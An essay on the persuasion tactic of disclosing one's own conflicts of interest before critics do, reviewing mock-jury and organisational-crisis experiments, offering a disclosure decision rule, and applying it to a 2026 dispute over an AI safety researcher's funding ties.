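# Stealing thunder: disclosing your own conflicts before critics attack your motives

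## What stealing thunder is, and why attacks on motives work

Stealing thunder means revealing a damaging fact about oneself before someone else does. Trial lawyers use the tactic, and psychologists have tested it since the early 1990s, at first on mock juries. It also matters to anyone who warns the public about a risk and is backed by a funder, employer or movement that a critic could point to.

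A dispute from September 2026 is an example of such criticism. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). A week later, Goertzel (2026), who has spent years trying to build general AI, replied in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. He wrote that Coxon had received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. Goertzel had the figure second hand and called it "online gossip", since the records no longer seemed to be public. The scholarship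 has no bearing on whether AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything", as Coxon warned, but a reader who hears about it may trust the warning less.

### Who reveals the fact

Lawyers disagree about whether to volunteer bad news. Those in favor call it "drawing the sting". Those against rely on sponsorship theory, which Stanchi describes in *Playing with Fire* (2008). According to this theory, jurors expect a lawyer to present the best case possible, so they assume a bad fact is important if the lawyer's own side brings it up. On this view, a lawyer whose client is suing for employment discrimination shouldn't mention that an earlier employer fired her, even if the other side probably will. The lawyer should instead wait and tell the jury in summation that the old dismissal has nothing to do with the case.

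*The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) reports two studies of students acting as jurors. In the first, 257 students read or heard one of three versions of an assault trial. Either nobody mentioned a damaging piece of evidence about the defendant, the prosecutor brought it up, or the defense attorney brought it up and the prosecutor then repeated it. The second study had a similar design, with 148 students and a negligence suit, except that a key witness revealed the damaging fact about himself. In both studies the fact did less harm when it came from the side it hurt, and the statistical analysis suggested that this was because jurors found that side more credible.

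Most later experiments use some or all of those three conditions: stealing thunder, third-party disclosure (called "thunder" in the trial studies) and no disclosure. Comparing stealing thunder with third-party disclosure shows what a speaker gains by going first when the fact will come out anyway. Only a comparison with no disclosure shows what a speaker loses by revealing a fact that would otherwise have stayed hidden. In *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024) had 201 Canadian students read about an anti-corruption politician whose team took money from a prohibited donor. All of the students learned of the donation, either from the politician or from an oversight committee, so the experiment can't show whether the politician should have kept quiet.

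Stealing thunder also differs from apologizing, because the speaker need not express remorse or even explain. Dolnik, Case and Williams, in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* (2003), found that the tactic worked on mock jurors even without good news to soften the bad fact, which many lawyers assume is necessary (he was convicted ten years ago, but look at his volunteer work since). Kipling Williams, who worked on both trial studies, said in Purdue News' *Prof explains courtroom persuasion strategies, trial tactics* (2005) that the tactic works because the attorney and the client look honest, and because jurors think the news can't be so bad if the attorney is willing to raise it.

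### What makes a speaker believable

Psychologists use the term "source credibility" for how believable a speaker is. In the classic demonstration, Hovland and Weiss (1951) attributed identical texts to different sources. Readers at first discounted the texts attributed to untrustworthy sources, but over time they tended to stop associating the content with its source.

Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues divide credibility into trustworthiness (is the speaker honest?), expertise (does the speaker know the subject?) and lack of bias. Older work often treated bias as part of trustworthiness. The psychologist Laura Wallace and colleagues separated the two in a 2020 study that included an experiment on 169 undergraduates, as Courthouse News reported. The students read a made-up story about aid workers, one of whom, Roger, recommended sending aid to a place called Rutu. When the story gave Roger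 a previous connection to Rutu, students judged him biased and found his recommendation less credible, though they still thought him trustworthy, expert and likable, according to Science 2.0. Wallace's everyday example is a grandmother who says her grandson is the best soccer player around, whom people would consider biased but not dishonest.

Listeners can also adjust for a source's bias in a way they can't for dishonesty. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked people to value used cars from the estimates of sources who varied in mechanical skill and who were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller, or neutral. An estimate from a seller's friend who knows engines is still useful, because the buyer can assume it is too high and adjust for that. The buyer can't do the same with a liar's estimate, because there is no way to tell which direction the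 lie goes or how far.

### Can't see it, or won't say it

In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken gave names to two suspicions a listener can have about a speaker. With knowledge bias, the listener thinks the speaker's background has distorted the speaker's beliefs. With reporting bias, the listener thinks the speaker may know the truth but has reason to say something else.

*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) reports an experiment in which participants read about a small western town whose main company was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal drastically and risk financial trouble, or gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favor of the river. Some participants learned that he had earlier ties to environmental interests, others that he had ties to industry. The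 researchers also varied his audience, which was either company workers, or environmentalists and businessmen who lived off tourism.

Participants expected a former ally of the environmentalists to speak up for the river. They judged him sincere, but he persuaded them less than a man with industry ties who gave the same speech. When the candidate said what his audience wanted to hear, participants judged him both insincere and unpersuasive. Wood explains both results by the way people look for causes. Listeners have less reason to think the facts explain a speech if the speaker's past or audience is enough to explain it, and the facts become the most likely explanation if neither would predict what he says. Wood also cites an exception, a 1968 study by Koeske and Crano in which a speaker who confirmed expectations lost a little credibility but persuaded people as well as a speaker about whom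 they had no expectations.

This largely explains why the reply to Coxon had force. People wouldn't expect an employee to attack his own employer publicly, and by Goertzel's account Coxon even left two months before his equity vested. Goertzel then brings up two things from Coxon's earlier past, the scholarship and a 2021 fellowship at a London institution that had reportedly taken money from funds linked to effective altruism (EA), the movement from which many funders and staff of AI safety groups come. Readers who know this past would expect such a warning from Coxon. Goertzel grants that the alarm "seems heartfelt" but says Coxon saw the labs through an EA "lens", which is a charge of knowledge bias. The same post alleges an organized media strategy, which is closer to a charge of reporting bias.

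Volunteering an embarrassing tie gives listeners a reason to think the speaker is honest, which helps against a suspicion of reporting bias. It may do little against a suspicion of knowledge bias, because listeners who suspect it already accept that the speaker is honest.

### How an attack on motives compares with an attack on the evidence

Scientists in contested fields often face personal attacks. Of the 30 climate researchers interviewed for *Coping with an antagonistic climate* (2025), 21 had experienced hostile or otherwise difficult encounters with the public or stakeholders, or had seen close colleagues experience them. They frequently faced personal attacks but seldom criticism of the content of their research.

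Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, measured how such attacks affect belief. They ran the experiment with 439 American college students and repeated it with 199 US adults aged 23 to 83. Each participant read 24 short science claims, 12 of which were included only to disguise the purpose of the study. The other 12 were invented or obscure, so that nobody would hold a firm opinion beforehand. In one, a Dr. Martinez said that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Six of these 12 claims stood alone, and six came with one extra sentence that attacked the research, the researcher or both. For the foot powder, the conflict-of-interest attack was that Martinez had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for over eight years, and the attack on the evidence was that the study had no control group.

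Participants then rated how strongly they favored or opposed the claim itself on a six-point scale. Barnes and colleagues compared each answer with the average for the same claim presented alone. The table shows the average drop in support, in points.

| Extra sentence | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The researcher fabricated data for this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
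| The researcher fabricated data for an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The researcher has a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The researcher's degree is from a weak university | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Peers think the researcher sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

A paid consultancy did about as much damage as a flawed study. It looks worse among the adults, 0.83 against 0.57, but the top four rows did not differ reliably in either group. Barnes and colleagues had wrongly predicted that attacks on the person alone would do less damage than attacks on the evidence. The two attacks on competence had no reliable effect. Their explanation is that misconduct and conflicts of interest cast doubt on a scientist's integrity and goodwill, which people seem to care about more than ability. The result also fits an older observation they cite, that laypeople often can't judge the science directly and so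 decide whom to trust before deciding what is true.

These numbers may not apply directly to a public dispute. Participants had no prior views, the scientist never got to answer, and the questionnaire stated each attack as fact. Nine of the twelve claims were biomedical, and so quite different from a forecast of catastrophe. Participants may also not have understood why a missing control group matters, which would make attacks on motives look stronger by comparison than they are. Barnes and colleagues reply that the sentences describing the flaws presented them as flaws. Scientists may react differently, since an earlier study by Wolters and colleagues found that they put far more weight on a researcher's methods than on the source of the funding. Still, the experiment is a fair model of someone meeting an unfamiliar claim and one line about who pays the person making it.

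### The fact and what a critic draws from it

Barnes and colleagues say they measured what does influence people, not what should. An example with invented numbers helps show how much a motive should matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a danger is real. An independent scientist would warn about it 80 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't, so that scientist's warning should raise the reader's estimate to about 67 percent. A scientist whose sponsor likes warnings might warn 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 60 percent of the time if it weren't. The same warning should then raise the estimate only to about 27 percent. If the scientist would warn whatever the facts, the estimate should stay at 20 percent.

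So a true conflict of interest is a good reason to rely less on the speaker's word, and a critic who raises it gives the audience useful information. At most, the conflict can justify giving the scientist's warning no weight. It can't justify lowering the estimate below where it stood before the scientist spoke, and it doesn't weaken evidence that readers can check for themselves. It's impossible to tell whether the participants in the experiment discounted too much, because nobody rated the claims without a scientist's name attached.

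The critic then usually infers that a speaker who took money is saying what the funders want, or that a danger is made up because the person warning of it belongs to a certain circle. This kind of inference can look fairer than it is. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation*, a review of experiments on fallacies, covers work in which people judged a personal attack less unreasonable when it took the form of a question about the speaker's authority. An attack in this form seems more reasonable because it is often proper to question a speaker's authority.

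A speaker can disclose a fact but needs argument to answer what critics infer from it. AI companies do sell the thing they warn about, and cynics infer that the warnings are hype, a distraction from present harms, or a bid for rules that would shut out competitors. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) responds by pointing to people without that stake. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks only the companies are worried. It is weaker against the suspicion that a company is sincerely worried and also uses the worry commercially.

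Goertzel's post mixes the two kinds of material. The scholarship claim can be checked, and somebody in Coxon's position could settle it by publishing the sum and the date. Part of what Goertzel infers from the scholarship is reasonable. If Coxon was already worried about AI before he joined a lab, his resignation is weaker evidence that something he saw there alarmed him. Goertzel also says Coxon probably timed his exit as part of an orchestrated campaign. Disclosing funding would not answer that claim, because it depends on who knew of the posts beforehand and who helped to spread them.

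## Deciding whether to speak first

Someone in Coxon's position has to choose before any critic has written anything. If he mentions the scholarship himself, some people will immediately trust his warning less. If he says nothing, he loses nothing unless somebody else finds it, and then he probably loses more. Trial lawyers tend to see disclosure as the easy choice. Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Stealing thunder*, quote a textbook by Mauet and McCrimmon, who tell advocates that a fact they keep back will come from the opponent "with twice the impact". Experiments only partly support this. Going first usually works better than letting an opponent reveal the fact, but usually worse than if the fact never comes out, and in several studies it made no difference.

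### What mock jurors did

In the assault trial that Williams and colleagues gave their students, the defendant had earlier convictions for the same crime. Stanchi reports that jurors were least likely to think him guilty if they never heard of the convictions, and most likely if they heard of them from the prosecutor. Jurors who heard of them from his own lawyer, who called them irrelevant to guilt, came in between. Going first helped the defendant, but he would have done better if nobody had mentioned the convictions.

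Even that partial benefit is uncertain. In the version where the defense raised the convictions first, the judge also told the jurors that the convictions had no bearing on guilt, and that instruction may explain some of the benefit. Robert Klonoff and Paul Colby, who defend sponsorship theory, also object that the defense never responded when the prosecutor raised the convictions, and Stanchi accepts this objection. The experiment therefore compares an early answer with no answer, while a real lawyer chooses between answering early and answering late.

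Rice and Leggett's study of opening statements in a suit against a carmaker has the same weakness. A young man who had been drinking had died when his car overturned. When his family's lawyer dealt with the drinking before the defense did, jurors rated her more honest and the defense lawyer less honest and less persuasive. This is the only sign in the trial studies that going first can hurt the critic as well as help the speaker.

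The negligence suit that Williams and colleagues used is a better guide for someone who warns about a risk, because the person with the awkward past was an expert witness. A shipyard worker who had worked around asbestos died of lung cancer. The plaintiff's expert relied on medical records to testify that asbestos had caused the cancer, but in an earlier trial he had testified that nobody could validly determine a cause that way. He gave the same weak answer whether he or the defense brought this up, that an expert can testify for both sides of a controversial issue. Because his answer didn't change, Klonoff and Colby's objection doesn't apply.

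When the expert raised the earlier testimony himself, 65 percent of the student jurors found for the plaintiff, compared with 43 percent when the defense raised it and 58 percent when nobody did. The difference between 65 and 43 percent was statistically reliable. The difference between 65 and 58 percent is weak evidence that disclosing is better than having nothing to disclose, because each version had only about 50 of the 148 students, so seven percentage points is three or four people.

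Williams and colleagues also asked jurors whether asbestos had caused the worker's cancer, the question in the trial closest to "is the danger real?". The answers did not differ reliably across the three versions. The expert's candor helped his side win, and jurors found him more credible than when the defense exposed him, but there is no good evidence that it made them more likely to believe his testimony.

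### With and without an excuse

Dolnik and colleagues used a case in which a head-on collision killed one driver and left the other with minor injuries. The surviving driver stood trial for vehicular homicide, and the damaging fact was that he had been drinking at a party beforehand. In one version he volunteered this and added that he had felt able to drive. In another he admitted it without explanation.

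Jurors returned reliably fewer guilty verdicts after the bare admission than after the prosecutor drew out the same fact. They also returned fewer after the admission with the excuse, but that difference wasn't reliable. Oddly, only the version with the excuse made him more credible. The researchers thought that jurors may have found the excuse self-serving, and they allowed that a better one might have worked, so the experiment doesn't show that spin never helps.

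### Companies with something to admit

After earlier tests in courtroom settings, Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) tested stealing thunder in an organizational crisis. According to Struthers and McMinn (2012), in *The Effects of Thunder, Stereotyping, and Cognitive Load on Impression Formation*, participants read that a Pepsi product was making people sick, and the researchers varied whether the company had revealed this. Participants liked Pepsi better and found it more credible when it had revealed the problem itself.

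Fennis and Stroebe (2013), in *Softening the blow*, also measured what people did. They had 65 students at a Dutch university read a news story about AescuMed, an invented drug company whose cholesterol drug could cause headaches. In one version, the company announced the problem at a press conference. In the other, an outside agency discovered it. The students could then order a free CD-ROM with a health check from the same company. Of the 34 who read that the company had come forward, 20 ordered it, compared with 4 of the 31 who read that the agency had found the problem. That is a very large difference for a small sample, and ordering a free disc takes little commitment.

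Their other two experiments varied the company's past. In one, a company had spilled chemical waste into the Rhine, and in the other, an insurer had rejected almost every claim, including justified ones. Some students also read that the company had a history of failures or misconduct, and others that it had a history of prizes and satisfied customers or shareholders. Students trusted a company with a bad history more if it had broken the news itself, but for a company with a good history, it made no difference who broke it.

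Fennis and Stroebe's explanation is that nobody expects a disreputable company to be candid, so people learn something new about it when it is, while a good reputation protects a company from the bad news anyway. They didn't measure trust before the bad news, so the claim about good reputations is a guess. The insurer with the bad record still ended up less trusted than the one with the good record, even after it confessed.

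One audience may admire a researcher who warns about AI, while another may see the same person as part of a suspicious circle. If the company results carry over to individuals, which these experiments didn't test, volunteering a tie to EA funders would matter most to people who already distrust EA. Admirers probably wouldn't care who mentioned it first.

### Why going first might help

Psychologists disagree about how the tactic works, which affects how much a speaker can expect to gain from it. If disclosing a conflict makes the speaker look honest, people could also trust the rest of what the speaker says, including the warning. If it only makes the conflict seem less serious, it limits some of the damage but has no further benefit.

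The case for honesty starts from the finding that people believe a speaker who goes against expectation or self-interest. Kotowski (2004), in *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*, cites the psychologist Robert Cialdini's account of a waiter who earned bigger tips than his colleagues. When a customer ordered a dish that wasn't good that night, the waiter said so and suggested something slightly cheaper. Customers decided that he knew the kitchen and was on their side, and then ordered more on his advice. Williams and colleagues' statistical analysis suggested that going first influenced the verdict through the speaker's credibility. Fennis and Stroebe likewise found that trustworthiness explained why people thought better of a company that had confessed.

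Dolnik and colleagues tested more strictly whether going first changes verdicts by changing credibility. Going first had to affect both, and its effect on verdicts had to shrink once the analysis held credibility constant. Kotowski reports that their data failed the last requirement, but doubts that this settles the matter. Williams and colleagues had built their credibility score from three questions, one each about how trustworthy, prepared and convincing someone was, and Dolnik and colleagues don't say clearly how they built theirs. Credibility could also explain only part of the effect. And asking jurors how convincing someone is comes close to asking them for their verdict, which would make credibility look like a better explanation than it is.

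Dolnik and colleagues suggest that stealing thunder works by changing what the evidence means to jurors. On their account, jurors expect each side to present whatever helps it, so when a defendant volunteers that he had been drinking, they are puzzled and decide that the drinking can't matter very much. Jurors did read the evidence as less damaging when the defendant's side had raised it, which is the opposite of what sponsorship theory predicts. But when Kotowski asked 180 students to rate how good or bad various admitted facts were, they rated a fact no more favorably when the person it concerned had volunteered it.

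Another explanation is that old news is no news, so an opponent gains little by repeating a fact the audience already knows. Nguyen and colleagues mention a related idea, commodity theory, which holds that people value information more when it is hard to get. A fact that someone hid would then seem weightier than one they disclosed themselves. The old-news explanation doesn't fit courtroom disclosure well. Dolnik and colleagues found that going first worked whether or not opposing counsel later mentioned the fact, and if counsel never mentions it, there is no repetition to weaken.

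It fits newsrooms better. Struthers and McMinn describe work by Ondrus (1998), who asked journalists about a political candidate who had failed to pay $300,000 in child support. They found the story less interesting when the candidate had revealed it than when an investigative reporter had. In real scandals, Ondrus found that newspapers ran far more articles when a reporter had broken the news, although they didn't place those stories more prominently. Politicians may, however, confess mainly to smaller scandals. When Ondrus had participants write the story themselves, they wrote longer articles about the politician who had confessed, perhaps because a confession was so unusual.

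The best-supported explanation for why stealing thunder works on jurors is that it changes what the damaging information means to them, with some help from the speaker's apparent honesty. Whether the information is old news probably matters more to a reporter deciding if a story is worth writing. Someone who warns about AI and discloses a grant can reasonably hope that people will make less of the grant and that fewer journalists will treat it as a discovery. They have much less reason to hope that the disclosure will make the warning more persuasive.

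### When the benefit disappears

In *How Processing Resources Shape the Influence of Stealing Thunder on Mock-Juror Verdicts*, Howard, Brewer and Williams (2006) played mock jurors a recording of a trial, which they made hard for some to follow by using low volume, fast speech and more complicated words. Stealing thunder reduced guilty verdicts only among these jurors. They seem to have used the speaker's credibility as a shortcut, which jurors who could follow the evidence didn't need. If that is right, disclosing a tie should help more in a short television clip than with a legislator's aide who reads the whole technical report. But an unpublished study by Ondrus and Williams that Kotowski cites found a larger effect when participants weren't mentally busy, so it would be unwise to plan around either result.

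The tactic also fails when somebody points it out. When Dolnik and colleagues had opposing counsel tell jurors that the defense had used stealing thunder on them, the benefit disappeared. Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, similarly found that going first worked for organizations when participants weren't explicitly aware that the message was trying to persuade them. In a public dispute, a critic can easily say that a researcher mentioned the grant only to disarm people, and anyone who has read that EA runs an organized media strategy will be ready to believe it. The hostile audience that has the most to learn from a disclosure is therefore also the most likely to see it as a maneuver.

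Struthers and McMinn list three studies, all on dating, that looked for the effect and did not find it. In one by Zablocki (1996), a woman working with the researcher flirted with male participants and asked whether they would go on a date. By Kotowski's figures, 70 percent agreed when she told them that she had a sexually transmitted infection, 60 percent when they never learned of it, and 50 percent when they found out from a pill bottle. Advocates of the tactic would predict this order, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. El-Hajje (1993) found no reliable difference for a recovering alcoholic in a video dating advertisement, nor did Law (2008) for a man with HIV.

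Kotowski's own experiment is the most thorough of the failures. Each of the 180 students read three stories, about a courtroom, a job interview and a dating situation. Kotowski varied who revealed the bad fact, whether the speaker answered it, and whether the reader knew that somebody else might have revealed it. Almost none of this affected how credible or persuasive the speaker seemed. In the courtroom and dating stories, though, the bad fact did no reliable damage even when somebody else revealed it, so speaking first had little damage to prevent. Kotowski suspects the students weren't trying very hard. The booklet was 25 pages long, and 33 of the 180 students left so many blanks that they had to hand it in again.

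Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues pooled six of their own experiments, including unpublished ones, and found that self-disclosure produced only a small gain in trustworthiness over third-party disclosure (r = .13). Kotowski had 30 people in each condition, and comparing two groups of that size would detect so small an effect only about one time in six. Kotowski's result is therefore evidence against a large, dependable effect, but it provides little evidence about whether the effect exists.

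### A rule for deciding

Let S be what the speaker loses by disclosing a conflict of interest, E what the speaker loses if somebody else reveals it, and p the chance that somebody will. A speaker who discloses is certain to lose S, while one who stays silent loses E if the conflict comes out and nothing if it stays hidden, for an average loss of p × E. The speaker should therefore go first when p × E is larger than S, or equivalently when p is larger than S divided by E.

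Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosing a grant lowers a researcher's credibility by 1.0 point and that a critic's revelation would lower it by 1.8 points. The threshold for disclosing is a 56 percent chance of exposure (1.0 divided by 1.8). At 40 percent, staying silent lowers credibility by 0.72 points on average and is the better choice. At 70 percent, it lowers credibility by 1.26 points, and the researcher should go first. If Mauet and McCrimmon are right that the fact does twice the damage coming from an opponent, the threshold is 50 percent.

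We can try the rule on real data from the experiments that include a silent condition. Kotowski's job applicant wanted to be a bank teller and had once lost a job for stealing money. The table's figures for this applicant are averages across the four versions in which he or she volunteered that fact.

| Experiment and outcome | Nobody reveals it | Speaker goes first | Someone else reveals it | Threshold |
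|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, asbestos trial: verdicts for the plaintiff | 58% | 65% | 43% | Below zero |
| Kotowski, job applicant: credibility (1 to 7) | 4.66 | 3.87 | 3.44 | 65% |
| Kotowski, job applicant: persuasiveness (1 to 100) | 66.7 | 44.2 | 53.2 | Above 100% |

If the results are taken at face value, the asbestos expert should always disclose first, and the job applicant should do so only if exposure is more likely than not. But if the applicant cares about persuading the manager rather than seeming credible, the same experiment's results imply that the applicant should never disclose first. These thresholds are imprecise, because the expert's gain over silence and the applicant's loss of persuasiveness compared with exposure could both be due to chance. Still, the answer depends heavily on what the speaker is trying to protect.

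*Applicants with a Tarnished Past* (Krylova, Longacre and Phillips, 2018) points to the same split between trust and persuasion. Its participants considered scenarios about job applicants with past wrongdoing. They trusted applicants who came forward somewhat more than those who apologized after an accusation, but were no more willing to hire them. Anyone using the rule for a public warning should decide first whether S and E stand for trust in the speaker or belief in the danger. The asbestos jurors rewarded the expert's candor without changing their minds about the cause of the cancer, which suggests that candor can increase trust without increasing belief.

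It is hard to estimate p, and people probably guess too low. It is the chance of exposure over the whole period in which the warning matters, not just during one interview. If critics have a 10 percent chance of finding a grant in any given year, they have a 57 percent chance of finding it within eight years, which is just past the threshold in the invented example. The chance also grows as the warning reaches more people. Few people would look up the scholarships of a researcher with 200 readers, but Coxon's came up within about a week of his posts.

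A critic may reach only part of the audience. If only a fifth of the people the speaker wants to convince would read the attack, the expected harm from staying silent is a fifth of what it would be if they all read it. A speaker who addresses both a government committee and a large online following may reasonably decide to disclose first to one but not the other.

The rule also assumes that silence does no harm until the fact comes out. But the speaker may have to dodge questions in the meantime, or turn down invitations where the subject might come up. If this does 0.2 points of harm in the invented example, the threshold drops from 56 to 44 percent, because the speaker avoids that harm by disclosing. An outright denial is worse, since it adds a lie to whatever the critic finds.

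Disclosure may be worth less if you wait until a journalist calls. In Krylova, Longacre and Phillips's scenarios, applicants who accepted responsibility when nobody was likely to find out earned more trust than applicants who blamed others when discovery was imminent. The two groups differed in both timing and whether they accepted responsibility, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference in trust came from timing. Kotowski told some participants that somebody else could reveal the fact, and this made no reliable difference to credibility. Still, people plausibly give less credit for an admission that looks forced, and if they do, waiting raises S just as p goes up.

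If a critic convincingly points out that the disclosure is a tactic, people may react to it just as they would to an exposure. In that case S equals E, the threshold is 100 percent, and disclosing first no longer makes you more persuasive, although it may still be the right thing to do.

### When there is a duty to disclose anyway

Under the professional rules Stanchi describes, a lawyer can't knowingly fail to disclose a directly adverse ruling from the controlling jurisdiction that the other side hasn't cited. The decision rule would recommend silence in these cases, because the opponent has missed the ruling and may never find it. In the late 1970s a commission proposed extending the duty to any authority that would probably have a substantial effect on an important issue. Opponents said this would turn the client's advocate into a disinterested servant of the public, and that lawyers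 would routinely ignore it. A 1972 survey of the District of Columbia bar gave some support to that prediction, with 93 percent saying they wouldn't disclose adverse authority that opposing counsel hadn't cited.

People who warn the public about a danger have a weaker excuse for staying silent about their conflicts than lawyers do, since they have no client to defend and usually claim to speak for the public's benefit. The decision rule counts only what the speaker loses, but silence can also harm the listener. In the earlier invented example, a listener who mistakes the sponsored scientist for an independent one puts the danger at 67 percent instead of 27. If nobody ever reveals the sponsor, the scientist loses nothing and the listener never corrects the mistake.

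That argument covers only facts that should change how much weight a listener gives the warning. A researcher who testifies about AI risk while holding a grant from an organization that campaigns on the issue should disclose the grant even if the chance of exposure is 5 percent. The same researcher's old drunk-driving conviction has no bearing on the testimony, so the researcher can use the threshold alone to decide whether to disclose it.

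## Listing the funding, ties and stakes that critics could raise

Speakers can apply the decision rule only to facts they think of, and they may overlook the awkward ones. Someone who remembers why they accepted a grant or joined a student society may think it too innocent to mention. It's safer to start from what critics have already said about people in a similar position. In autumn 2026, most criticism of people who warn of AI catastrophe concerned money, community ties or commercial stakes.

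Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, studied the criticism that followed Coxon's resignation on September 8. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts pushing the criticism, then sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling EA a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR (a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI models), and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Versions of these arguments had long existed, but each became much more frequent right after the resignation.

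Johnston is an advocate on the side of the people who warn. Johnston's main claim is that much of the criticism came from accounts with links to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House. Johnston grants that safety groups are well funded and deserve skepticism, and also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties. The method can't show how much of the criticism was organized. Johnston searched for accounts that promoted the criticism, so the accounts in the article aren't a fair sample of everyone who doubted Coxon. Posts as widely read as Coxon's would also have set off a burst of replies without any organizer.

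For someone drawing up a list, the facts critics can use matter more than who the critics are. The liability argument is about policy, so no disclosure can answer it, but the EA and METR attacks rest on facts about funding and membership. The "woke left" attack is in between. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of EA members leaned left. Their politics have little to do with whether AI is dangerous, but a listener might reasonably wonder whether someone who asks for regulation would have favored it anyway.

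### Money

In a well-known case from the right, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X in November 2025 that a network, the "Doomer Industrial Complex", had manufactured public distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025). Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture and has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. Weiss-Blatt argues that much of their money comes from a small circle of EA donors, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype's Jaan Tallinn.

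This argument is strongest if we assume that all those groups are sincere. Donors still choose which sincere people get salaries, press officers and travel budgets, so the public hears more from them than from equally sincere people without donors. The number of warnings then depends partly on the evidence and partly on what a few donors believe.

In the invented example from earlier, one warning from an independent scientist raised the reader's estimate from 20 to about 67 percent. A second warning from an equally reliable scientist who investigated separately should raise it to about 94 percent. But if the second scientist took the conclusion from the first, the estimate should stay at 67 percent. Real groups with the same funder are somewhere in between, because they do some of their own research but also read each other's work and hire each other's staff.

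Sacks's word "manufactured" implies that people would not distrust AI without the donors, which a count of groups and grants can't show. Forlini reports loud warnings in September 2026 from Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic and can get attention without foundation grants.

Critics have also put forward large totals, which count different things. The technology publication Pirate Wires added up the spending of several grantmakers. *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, looked at Coefficient Giving alone. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger. Weiss-Blatt's total rose from more than $1 billion in 2025 to about $2.9 billion in an October 2026 map.

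| Total | Who gives it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than $1 billion | Weiss-Blatt, 2025 | Past gifts by a few donors to study or reduce existential risk from AI |
| About $2.9 billion | Weiss-Blatt, October 2026 | Past and projected funding, added together |
| $1.25 billion | Pirate Wires | Spending in 2025 by six EA-aligned grantmakers |
| Nearly $490 million | Jacobin | Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants for long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety |
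| About $40 billion a year | Stan | Expected new American giving from AI wealth, to any cause, if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares |

Coefficient Giving is presumably one of the six grantmakers in the $1.25 billion total. By Jacobin's figures, it gave away roughly $840 million in 2025, of which about $350 million was unrelated to long-term or existential risk, including about $150 million for global health and development. The $2.9 billion total combines money groups have already received with money they may never get.

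Expected money belongs on a speaker's list of possible conflicts. A researcher who has applied for a grant has a reason not to annoy the foundation, perhaps a stronger one than a researcher who finished spending its money three years ago.

Listeners can judge a speaker's funding better if they know how much each funder gives, what share of the budget that is, when the money ends, and whether the funder campaigns on the same issue. A total for the whole field tells them little about one speaker. The share matters because a group might close if it lost a foundation that provides 60 percent of its budget, but would hardly be affected by losing one that provides 5 percent. Fellowships, prizes, paid travel and free services belong on the list too.

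Researchers should also list any funder they know they share with the journalists who interview them. In the Wall Street Journal, Kessler (2026) complains in *‘Effective Altruism’ Is Another Term for Media Bias* that EA money is placing journalists in newsrooms to report on how AI will kill everyone. If one foundation pays both the researcher and the reporter, viewers will probably take the interview for independent coverage.

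### Community ties

Critics on the left worry less about funding than about how small the AI world is. Josh Marshall opens Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, from October 2026, by saying how odd it is that an industry calls AI essential and inevitable and also says it may soon exterminate us. Marshall adds that rationalists, longtermists and effective altruists are everywhere among both the people building AI and the people warning about it.

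If that's right, agreement between a company and its critics is weaker evidence than it looks. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's posts that "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Companies rarely agree with people who resign in protest, so this would strike someone who sees Coxon and Anthropic as opponents, but it would carry less weight with a reader who thinks both sides learned the same arguments from the same people.

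Shared opinions can also come from shared evidence. People who study a danger get to know each other whether or not they are right about it, so their membership in the same community is a poor guide to whether their warning is true. But it does help a listener judge how many separate opinions ten signatures represent.

Jacobin argues instead that EA has become a way of supporting a small, privileged group around the tech industry. In 2025, nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's $840 million in grants, or 58 percent, went to AI safety, compared with 18 percent to global health and development. According to Jacobin, much of the AI safety money pays for conferences, think tanks and fellowships that serve as "a playground and safety net" for insiders.

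Funding and personal ties could affect a speaker's judgment without any donor instructing them. Suppose a researcher got her fellowship, her job and most of her friends through the movement. She would lose some of that if she decided the danger was small, but nothing if she decided it was large. She may be entirely honest and still check arguments that the danger is small more strictly.

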